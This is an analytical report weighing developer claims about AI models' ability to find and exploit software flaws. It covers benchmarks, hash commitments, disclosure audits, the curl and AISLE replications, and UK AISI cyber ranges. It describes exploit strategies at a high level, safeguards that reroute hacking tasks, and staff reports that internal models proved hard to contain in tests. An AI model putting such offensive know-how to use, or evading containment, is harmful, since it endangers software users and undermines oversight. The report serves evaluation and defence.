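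- It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, with no human help.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

This standard is demanding, but OpenAI both wrote it and judged whether Astra met it. The public evidence covers only part of it. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results are serious, and they include a sandbox escape, which was not part of Anthropic's Firefox test. But the standard refers to "many" critical systems, and these results cover only one browser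 and one operating system. OpenAI also did not say how much the experts helped.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside firm Irregular, adds some support. It reports that the model found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. For one, in a popular open-source database, the model wrote an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in working systems, so readers have to trust Irregular instead of OpenAI.

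### Why a perfect score can mean little

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. A model gets the faulty version and the patch that fixed it, and software scores the result on 16 steps, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. In May, less than four months before Astra's perfect score, Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws.

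OpenAI questioned that score because the flaws are old and public, so the training data may have included discussions of them or even finished exploits. A model that recalls a solution gets the same score as one that works it out. Carlini and colleagues had seen this happen with Mythos Preview, which in a few cases referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws.

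OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. It reported that Astra took control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text to do it. A model that does worse on recent flaws than on old ones has probably relied on memory to some extent, but the recent set may also be harder. According to Epoch AI, experts know or strongly suspect that an attacker can use each of the ExploitBench flaws to run code, while a fresh set of serious flaws may include some that nobody can exploit that far.

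ExploitBench is also now saturated, so it can't distinguish Astra from a better model or a slightly worse one. Old tests can therefore both exaggerate a model's skill and fail to show differences between models.

The strongest result in OpenAI's new test was unplanned. While attacking the 20 known flaws, Astra found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploit. It could not have memorized these flaws, because nobody had reported them. Anthropic also moved from benchmarks to searching real software to rule out memorization. But such a search produces a list of successes that the developer can choose from, whereas a benchmark gives each model the same tasks.

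### The case for discounting company claims

Skeptics have good reasons to be wary. Anthropic and OpenAI both gain customers, investors and political attention if people believe that their models are extraordinarily powerful. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to attack about 40 known Linux flaws, the model succeeded on more than half, and Anthropic wrote up only the two successes that it thought showed the model at its best. In April, only a small group of people could repeat the work.

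An earlier announcement had also been hard to check. In February, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws and described three of them. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, found that none of the three seemed to have a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Two of the fixes had not reached a released version, and he wondered whether the same was true of the other 498 or more.

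Newport, who discounts such claims until outsiders have checked them, saw solid incremental progress on the CyberGym benchmark, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. The Firefox test alone suggests a ninetyfold jump. Neither comparison is very good. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, which would bring the best models' scores closer together, and the Firefox total depends heavily on two flaws in the browser.

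One reply to Newport is that a company that expects to be checked pays for false claims. Suppose a bluff brings a gain G, exposure would cost L, and the chance of exposure is p. Bluffing is worthwhile only if

G > p × L

If exposure would cost a company five times what a bluff brings in, the company should bluff only when it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20 percent. Anthropic said it would publish the flaws within months, and it told dozens of large companies that their software was at risk. Both choices raised the chance of exposure, so inventing the flaws outright would have been foolish.

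The argument supports specific statements that someone else can test, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration. Carlini and colleagues called their announcement a "watershed moment", for example, and nobody can prove that it wasn't one. The argument also gives little support to counts of severe flaws when the model rated the severity.

Another reply is that Anthropic itself published much of the evidence the skeptics cite. Its documents report the missing browser protections, the two flaws behind most of the 181 successes and the failed Linux attacks, all of which a company that wanted only to impress could have left out.

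The objection that outsiders had not replicated the results also weakened within weeks. Outsiders designed ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own models on it, and the designers then reviewed the transcripts and verified the results. The version of V8 tested had its internal sandbox switched on, so the 21 successes partly address the complaint about Firefox, though they gave control of only one browser tab, not the whole computer. Seunghyun Lee, one of the designers, wrote that he and another expert had once considered the plan behind one of the exploits and dropped it as too complex.

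Newport's rule therefore seems right for claims about how historic a model is, but too harsh for results that outsiders could examine. Anthropic offered a third option for flaws that were still secret in April.

### How the hashes work

Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws in detail without helping attackers, so in April it published only hashes of its documents about them. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a file of any length. The procedure goes like this:

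1. Anthropic writes a document that describes a flaw or contains an exploit.
2. It runs the document through a public formula called SHA-3, which in this case produces a string of 224 bits. Changing one comma in the document would produce a completely different string.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the document secret.
4. It reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software and gives them time to fix it.
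5. It publishes the document. Anyone can run it through the same formula and see whether the string matches.

Attackers learn nothing from the string because it is practically impossible to work backward from it to a long, unpredictable document. Anthropic also has no practical way to swap in another document later, because it would have to find one that gives the same string. Even preparing two matching documents in advance would take about 2¹¹² tries with the best general method, or more than 100 million years at a billion billion tries a second.

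A match proves that the document existed, word for word, when the string became public. It doesn't show whether the document is any good, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files "could be empty". Nor does it show which model found the flaw, how much help it had, whether the exploit works on a well-protected machine or how severe the flaw is. People argued over which Claude model had discovered the FreeBSD flaw until a statement from Carlini settled the matter, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. That blog accepted his word but argued that the flaw proved little, because cheaper models could find it too.

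Anthropic later set up a public ledger of thousands of hashes, each with a "date committed". That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the day they first saw it.

### How many of the promised documents have appeared

The April post listed 15 hashes. They cover two browser exploits, a flaw in cloud software, six documents on gaining full control of a computer from an ordinary account, a way past a phone's lock screen, a remote crash of an operating system, three flaws in encryption software and one logic error in Linux. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document it represents within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For anything it had reported by April 7, the deadline was August 20. It has apparently not replaced any of the 15 in the post.

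Some of the flaws have probably become public through Anthropic's dashboard. On November 2, it included a flaw in Firecracker, which isolates customers' programs in the cloud, and one in the encryption library Botan that let an attacker bypass certificate checks. It also listed flaws that let ordinary users take full control of FreeBSD and Linux machines. These flaws fit the April descriptions well, but the dashboard uses a longer version of SHA-3 on a different kind of document, so nobody can confirm a match with the April strings until Anthropic publishes the original files.

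None of the public CVE records on the dashboard obviously matches the two browser exploits. The exploits matter most because they would show that the model got past protections the Firefox test lacked.

The larger ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on November 2, is further along. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12 percent. In April, they had patched fewer than 1 percent of all findings. About 95 CVE records were public. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94.2 percent. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed most of the nearly 38,000 candidates. The totals also combine findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so they can't show how much the new model added.

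Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has done the closest public audit of the ledger. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, published in June, Garrity (2026) complained that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, omitted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit, and left out the FreeBSD flaw from the announcement. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw.

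In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, and said the counts made him doubt Anthropic's accuracy figures. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice the number in the ledger. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

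The gap in severity is Garrity's best evidence. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a withdrawn entry need not be a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), editing the details of a finding gives it a new hash and retires the old one. The company also admitted in November that three of its October totals had been too high because it had counted many findings twice. Garrity concludes that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws and that the published numbers do not add up, and both points seem correct.

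### What the partners said

Members of Project Glasswing could test Mythos Preview on their own code, and Epoch AI collected reports from several of them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in less than three weeks frontier models had matched a year of penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious exploit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that the model was better than earlier ones and had helped to "identify additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code.

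Some of these statements are more informative than others. A partner with free credits and early access would probably praise any good model, so AWS's remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Palo Alto Networks gave a number, but it covered several models, including OpenAI's. Cloudflare's observation is the most useful because it is about a particular skill, which Palo Alto Networks also noticed.

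flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) makes the conflict-of-interest argument in its bluntest form. The partners vouch for the ability that justifies limiting the model to them, and some of them sell the products that frightened customers will then buy. This applies well to Palo Alto Networks. It applies less well to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which had to admit to flaws in its own browser. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers but said that it had found no new kinds of flaw.

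Partners were also not entirely free to speak at first, so their silence in the first weeks is weak evidence either way. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed its terms to let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. A critic quoted in Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* had objected that no one should be "contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic said it had adapted the rules as the program matured, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

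Wiblin noticed that governments, banks and software firms with more information than the public were acting as if Anthropic's claims were true. He acknowledged that nondisclosure agreements or a wish to stay on good terms with the company might explain their behavior.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026, both developers had agreed to closer inspection. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact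 confidential information and ask for delays.

Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer withhold the most important evidence. In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In an October review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public had lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring. Readers of the public version therefore got a more favorable picture than the evaluators did.

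Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its August risk report, with access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review included an objection that the company had removed an important incident completely when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic was candid in publishing the objection, but a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

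METR's two reports covered research speed and the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, but did not test the hacking claims. Access like that of a developer's staff could be the best way to find out how much human help Mythos Preview had in April, but nobody has yet published a check based on that access. Outside tests of hacking ability have come mostly from firms such as Irregular and from government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute.

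### What staff say and what release can settle

Employees know things that even evaluators may not. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

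These accounts are hard to dismiss as marketing, since a company doesn't usually want to hear that its next product is too dangerous to sell. But readers can't check who the sources are, how many people share their view or what the tests involved. The report also concerns unreleased models, so it is weak evidence for any particular claim about Mythos Preview.

Running a released model would be the simplest way for the public to check its hacking ability if safeguards didn't interfere. When the filters on Fable 5 detect hacking work, they send the task to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. A poor result from a public user shows that the filters work, not how well Fable 5 can hack without them. OpenAI's published results for Astra likewise come from a restricted access level called Daybreak Blue, not the version ordinary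 customers get.

Mythos 5 would be a better check on the April claims, because Anthropic says it is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In August, the company made it available in its Claude Security product and promised to expand its program for verified professionals (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). As more people independent of Anthropic use the model, the April claims should become easier to test, although Anthropic still decides who gets access.

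| Way of checking | Who chooses the test | Who can publish | Who can hold things back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| ExploitBench | Outside researchers | Researchers and developer | Developer, by not taking part |
| Hashes | Developer | Developer, and maintainers after a fix | Developer, until it publishes the document |
| Glasswing partners | Each partner, on its own code | Partner, more freely since May 2026 | Partner, and Anthropic through its terms |
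| METR at Anthropic | METR, with staff-like access | METR | Anthropic, through narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Assessor, within an agreed scope | Assessor | OpenAI, through redactions and requests for delay |
| Staff accounts | Nobody | Journalists | The sources |
| Public release | Anyone | Anyone | Developer, through safeguards |

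## Flaws found in real software and attempts to reproduce them with weaker models

Working software is a tougher test than a benchmark because nobody has prepared the answers and the code's maintainers can check each report. Maintainers fixed an unusually large number of flaws in 2026. It is harder to say how many of those fixes needed a model as good as Mythos Preview, because organizations had also begun searching much harder and cheaper models could recognize some of the same flaws.

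### From candidate to patch

Totals for flaws found by AI differ enormously depending on the stage at which the flaws are counted. First, a model flags a possible flaw, called a candidate. Reviewers confirm it if they can reproduce the problem, someone judges its severity, and the maintainers may eventually release a patch.

Anthropic gave figures for every stage in its first update on Project Glasswing, on May 22. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates. It rated about a quarter of them high or critical, and the numbers fell quickly from there:

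| Severe flaws in open-source software, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers found to be real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers found to be real and severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 includes some flaws that only the model had rated, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a review. Anthropic also applied the reviewers' 62 percent rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected that they included nearly 3,900 severe flaws. That projection is sound only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, but the reviewers may have started with the most convincing. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their own code, but outsiders can't check that total.

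Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so many flaws had led to so few patches. Anthropic said that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had barely begun, that some maintainers patch without announcing it, and that others were so overloaded they had asked the company to slow down. These reasons are plausible, but the share of reported flaws that have been patched has stayed low. Anthropic's May dashboard showed patches for 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, and by November the share was still only about 12 percent.

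This may be partly because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside firm's review. Some of those are probably false alarms, or real bugs that maintainers don't consider urgent. The number of confirmed flaws is the best measure of what the model achieved, but people are safer only once they have installed the patches.

### The jump in Firefox fixes

Firefox has the most detailed public record. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 25 in January 2026. The number rose to 60 to 70 in February and March, then to 423 in April.

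Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all in the Firefox 150 release, and outsiders reported 41 more. Mozilla's staff and tools found the other 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual input until something breaks. Mythos Preview therefore found roughly 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73 percent.

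Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases these ratings on the kind of crash a bug causes and doesn't usually try to build an exploit. Most of the 180 high-severity bugs would let an attacker take over a computer only in combination with other flaws. Mozilla's logs also show that the models repeatedly tried and failed to escape the browser's sandbox with a method that Mozilla's engineers had already blocked after human researchers used it.

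Mozilla gives much of the credit to its *harness*, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. Its early experiments with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false alarms to be useful. After Anthropic sent it a batch of Firefox flaws in February, Mozilla built a harness that has the model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, which filters out those it can't reproduce. Mozilla used the harness first with Claude Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview.

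Wiblin tried to separate the harness's effect from the model's. He credited the harness, Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's researchers with the rise from about 25 fixes a month to about 65, and Mythos Preview with most of the further rise. He concluded that the harness and the new model both contributed a lot. Monthly fixes grew by a factor of 2.6 in the first step and 6.5 in the second.

He mistakenly subtracted about 37 bugs from the 271 because he thought other models had found them. Mozilla credits all 271 to Mythos Preview, and the 37 or so that other models found belong to the separate group of 111. Correcting this slightly increases Mythos Preview's share but doesn't change his conclusion.

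The bigger problem is that the two steps don't separate the two causes. Mozilla kept improving its harness and ran it on more of the browser, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Anthropic's comparison, that Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148, has the same weakness. To measure the model's contribution, Mozilla would have had to run Opus 4.6 in the April harness, on the same files and for the same amount of time. Opus 4.6 might have found some of the 308 too. But it had already found some of the easier bugs in February and March, which made the search harder for Mythos Preview.

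April would have been a record month even without Mythos Preview. The other 115 or so fixes were more than four times the usual monthly total for 2025, and outsiders alone reported more bugs than Mozilla had fixed in a typical month.

### More ability or more searching

The same problem affects every count from 2026. In simplified form:

flaws found = searches run × new flaws found per search

Epoch AI counted high and critical CVE records from 21 notable organizations. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. The total can rise because a bigger budget pays for more searches or because a better model finds more flaws per search. Three times as many searches with a model that finds 20 percent more flaws per search would produce the May increase, and so would the same number of searches with a model that finds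 3.6 times as many.

Spending rose because Anthropic gave Glasswing members credits and OpenAI ran its own program, so Epoch AI doesn't treat the spike as proof of a leap in models' ability to find vulnerabilities. It also found no benchmark that could measure this ability well enough to tell, because those that models haven't saturated mostly test exploit development. It concluded only that Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms and rated severity more accurately than earlier models, which saves reviewers time.

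The Linux kernel shows that the rise spread beyond Anthropic's partners. For several years, each release fixed about 500 CVEs. TechSpot (2026) reported that the figure reached about 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts those figures at roughly 1,200 and nearly 2,000. Both sets of figures are readings of the same graph, from a slide by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases. AI tools found most of the recent flaws, but the great majority are low priority or affect obsolete parts of the kernel.

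Monthly kernel CVE counts can also jump for reasons unrelated to AI, because they depend partly on when maintainers are working. In July, 432 CVEs appeared in two days. Kroah-Hartman explained that his team had cleared a backlog after six weeks of conferences and vacations, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*.

### curl, the hard case

curl is a program and code library for transferring data, and it runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but the access never arrived. Someone who had it ran the scan for him and sent a report on May 6.

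The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, his security team spent some hours on them and found that one was a low-severity flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already explains. Epoch AI's count of four false positives is right only if it includes the ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of those were real.

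Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools he already had. He also said that AI tools in general were far better at finding problems than traditional code analyzers, and that Mythos might do better on other projects.

curl was an unusually difficult target. Other AI tools, including AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the problems were vulnerabilities. Even a far better model will find little if earlier tools have left little to find. The result could therefore mean that Mythos Preview was ordinary or that curl was nearly clean.

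Curl still had many flaws to find. Its next release, in June, fixed a record 18 CVEs, according to AISLE (2026), a security company that found six of them. One of those six was the oldest issue ever reported in curl, so it was already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. This makes Mythos Preview's single finding stronger evidence against the claim of a leap in discovery. However, the comparison is uneven, because one person ran one scan, while many researchers worked for weeks after Stenberg's post encouraged them to try.

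In a similar episode, Stenberg wrote on August 24 that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Within days AISLE had sent 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). An empty report from a leading model therefore doesn't prove that code is safe. But Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, didn't say which models his company had used or what the search had cost, so this was a comparison of products and can't show that a weaker model beat a stronger one.

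Stenberg's verdict in November was similar to his verdict in May, but based on more evidence. Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects had sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that his team accepted five, all low severity. Another 36 were real but harmless bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. He called the reports high quality but said they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. His team had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which reduced the number it accepted. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, so the result isn't a second test of Mythos.

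He is not skeptical of AI bug-hunting in general. He wrote that the invented reports that had plagued curl were practically gone, and that AI had been involved in all of the hundreds of reports the project had received in recent months. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to early May.

### The AISLE experiment

The evidence skeptics cite most often also comes from AISLE. Within days of the Mythos announcement, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe the system around a model matters more than the model. But Fort published the transcripts, so anyone can inspect the prompts.

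For the FreeBSD flaw, he gave eight models only the faulty function, told them it handled data from the network, including a length that an outsider could choose, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model got a single request and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

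Results on the OpenBSD flaw varied widely between models. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of errors, and another, Kimi K2, worked out most of it. The other six missed essential steps, including Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD but labeled the OpenBSD code robust. Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model's rank on one task poorly predicts its rank on another.

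Fort also tested models on a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. It puts a user's text in a list, shuffles the list and reads out a harmless constant. Some small models recognized that the program was safe, while several larger, more expensive ones didn't. This is weaker evidence against the big developers' models than it seems, because Fort first ran the test in May 2025, the exercise comes from a well-known public collection, and Opus 4.6 passed it.

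Fort's questions about exploits showed a clearer gap between the small models and Mythos Preview. He told seven of the models which protections FreeBSD lacked, and they sketched reasonable attacks. Then he gave them the problem Mythos Preview had faced. The full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview had split its attack across 15 requests, which none of the small models thought to do. A few suggested other ways around the limit, but Fort didn't test them. This fits Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview's real advance was in exploit development.

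A reader, Chase Brower, showed one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Two days after the announcement, Fort therefore added a test that gave six models the faulty and repaired versions three times each. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Most of the others nearly always reported a flaw, whether or not the code had been repaired.

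### Why recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one

A model that looks at one suspicious function can afford a high rate of false alarms. A model that searches a whole program can't, because nearly all of the code is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed. A model flags 90 percent of the flawed functions and 20 percent of the sound ones:

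true alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.20 × 9,990 = 1,998

Someone would have to read 2,007 reports to find nine flaws, about 223 for each. The false-alarm rate in this example is much lower than the two in three that Fort measured on the repaired function. At his rate, there would be 6,660 false alarms. A test on one function can't establish a model's general false-alarm rate, but the calculation shows why finding the flaw in all 18 runs isn't the same as finding it in an operating system.

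A second check greatly increases the share of reports that describe real flaws. If it rejects 95 percent of the false alarms and keeps 80 percent of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and seven flaws remain, so roughly one report in 15 describes a real flaw. The check can be running a test case, as Mozilla's harness does, or building an exploit, since a working exploit proves that the flaw exists. This is one way that skill at building exploits makes a model better at finding flaws.

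Fort conceded most of this in his original post. He had given his models the right function and sometimes a hint, such as to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, so he called their results an upper bound on what they could do alone. He argued that a well-designed harness supplies the same context automatically. Anthropic's harness narrowed each search to a single file, but it didn't specify which function or kind of arithmetic to check.

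### A search without the hints

AISLE then tested that reply. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a scanner that fits in a single file of about 1,700 lines. For every source file, a cheap model first writes a short security briefing, then uses it to look for flaws. The model then reviews its own findings skeptically over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence. It cannot run any code.

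Fort first gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, without saying which function to check. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, and four of the other five models found it at least twice. The extra review also reduced false alarms from the smallest model, which had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three earlier runs and now did so in none of three.

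The scanner then went through the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. AISLE's staff examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. When Fort wrote, a maintainer had confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. AISLE's model use that weekend, including the tests and a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100, excluding staff time.

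This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new bugs in a mature operating system, but weaker evidence that one would have made Anthropic's discovery. Fort argues that because the scanner treats each file separately, it would have caught the FreeBSD flaw in a full scan too. It probably would have flagged the flaw, but the flaw would also have had to rank in the top 30 or 40 among hundreds, and he didn't test that. The prompts also focused on memory errors in C and C++, the class that includes the FreeBSD flaw. When he tried the scanner on flaws AISLE had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful.

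### One experiment, cited several times

People repeated the first AISLE post's claims much more widely than its caveats. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schneier, Marcus and Newport all cited the post. Schneier concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. Marcus quoted the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as saying that small models had "recovered much of the same analysis". Newport repeated that remark, then listed Fort's experiment and Schneier's opinion among "several more similar findings".

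The Hugging Face remark was about Fort's experiment. Its wording matches a passage at the top of Fort's post, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Newport's essay. Newport had therefore presented one experiment as two, and Schneier based his opinion at least partly on the same source.

Counting the same evidence more than once can badly distort a conclusion. If Fort's result is twice as likely if Mythos Preview was ordinary than if it wasn't, it moves even odds to 2 to 1, but treating it as three independent results would move them to 8 to 1. Schneier's sentence also overstates what the experiment showed. The small models in Fort's first post didn't find anything by themselves, so "recognize" would have been accurate.

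A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, compared Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw. That comparison was fair to the first experiment but less so to the second, which did involve searching a larger body of code.

### What a fair replication would require

Nobody has published a comparison that would settle how much better Mythos Preview is at discovery. A convincing one would need several things:

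- Both models search the same complete, unpatched code, with no hints about where or what the flaws are.
- Neither model has seen the flaws in training. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws are now famous, so they are no longer suitable.
- The models get equal budgets, once in the same harness and once in whichever harness suits each best.
- The researchers count every alarm, including false ones, and the hours people spend checking them.
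- Maintainers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.
- The models try several projects, some of them barely audited, several times each.

AISLE's August result on curl met part of this standard, because the code was live, the maintainers judged the findings, and Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand. But the budgets and models were unknown, and Mythos had already been run on the same code. A full comparison would also have to test exploit development separately.

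The design isn't especially difficult. The main obstacle is still access to the model without its safeguards.

### Why success by cheap models could be worse news

If small open-weight models can do much of this work, holding Mythos Preview back protected people less than Anthropic hoped. Wiblin thought results like AISLE's were, if anything, a reason to worry more. Other developers' models are also useful for finding flaws. TechSpot reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

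Attackers can also get the kind of help that made Fort's first experiment unrealistic, because a published patch shows which function was faulty and how. Stenberg says as soon as curl announces a set of flaws, many researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes. An attacker can do the same, or attack the many machines that haven't installed the patch. To attack those machines, recognizing the flaw in an isolated function is most of the discovery work.

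Fort is more hopeful about the same results because cheap tools let every project search its own code without waiting for an invitation from Anthropic. A reasonable argument against alarm is that AISLE has been finding serious flaws with a mix of models since mid-2025, and if finding flaws had been the main thing holding attackers back, more damage might have been visible by the following spring. The harder step may be developing exploits, where the small models did worst.

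The maintainers are already short of time. Linux kernel developers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day. In October, the curl project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public because its team could no longer keep up in private. Stenberg admitted that this would give attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, and said he saw no way to avoid it.

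## Independent tests on simulated networks

A model that finds flaws and writes exploits may still be unable to carry out a whole attack on its own. Testers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to find out whether it can.

The best-known tests of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization in Britain's science and technology department. AISI designs its own tests and has no model to sell, so its results avoid the main objection to those that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models. It still depends on those companies for access, because only a developer can supply an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. AISI's most important results required a model that was unreleased, had its safeguards off, or both.

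### How AISI runs a test

AISI has had to make its tests harder several times since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

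Each of these tasks measures one skill in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out a long attack. To test that, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

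The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already broken in. Experts have planted weaknesses in the network and arranged them in a chain, so that each step makes the next one possible. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI records how many steps it completes and whether it reaches the end.

Those two scores can give very different impressions of the same progress. In a simplified range where a model passes every step with the same probability q, its chance of finishing is:

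chance of finishing = q³²

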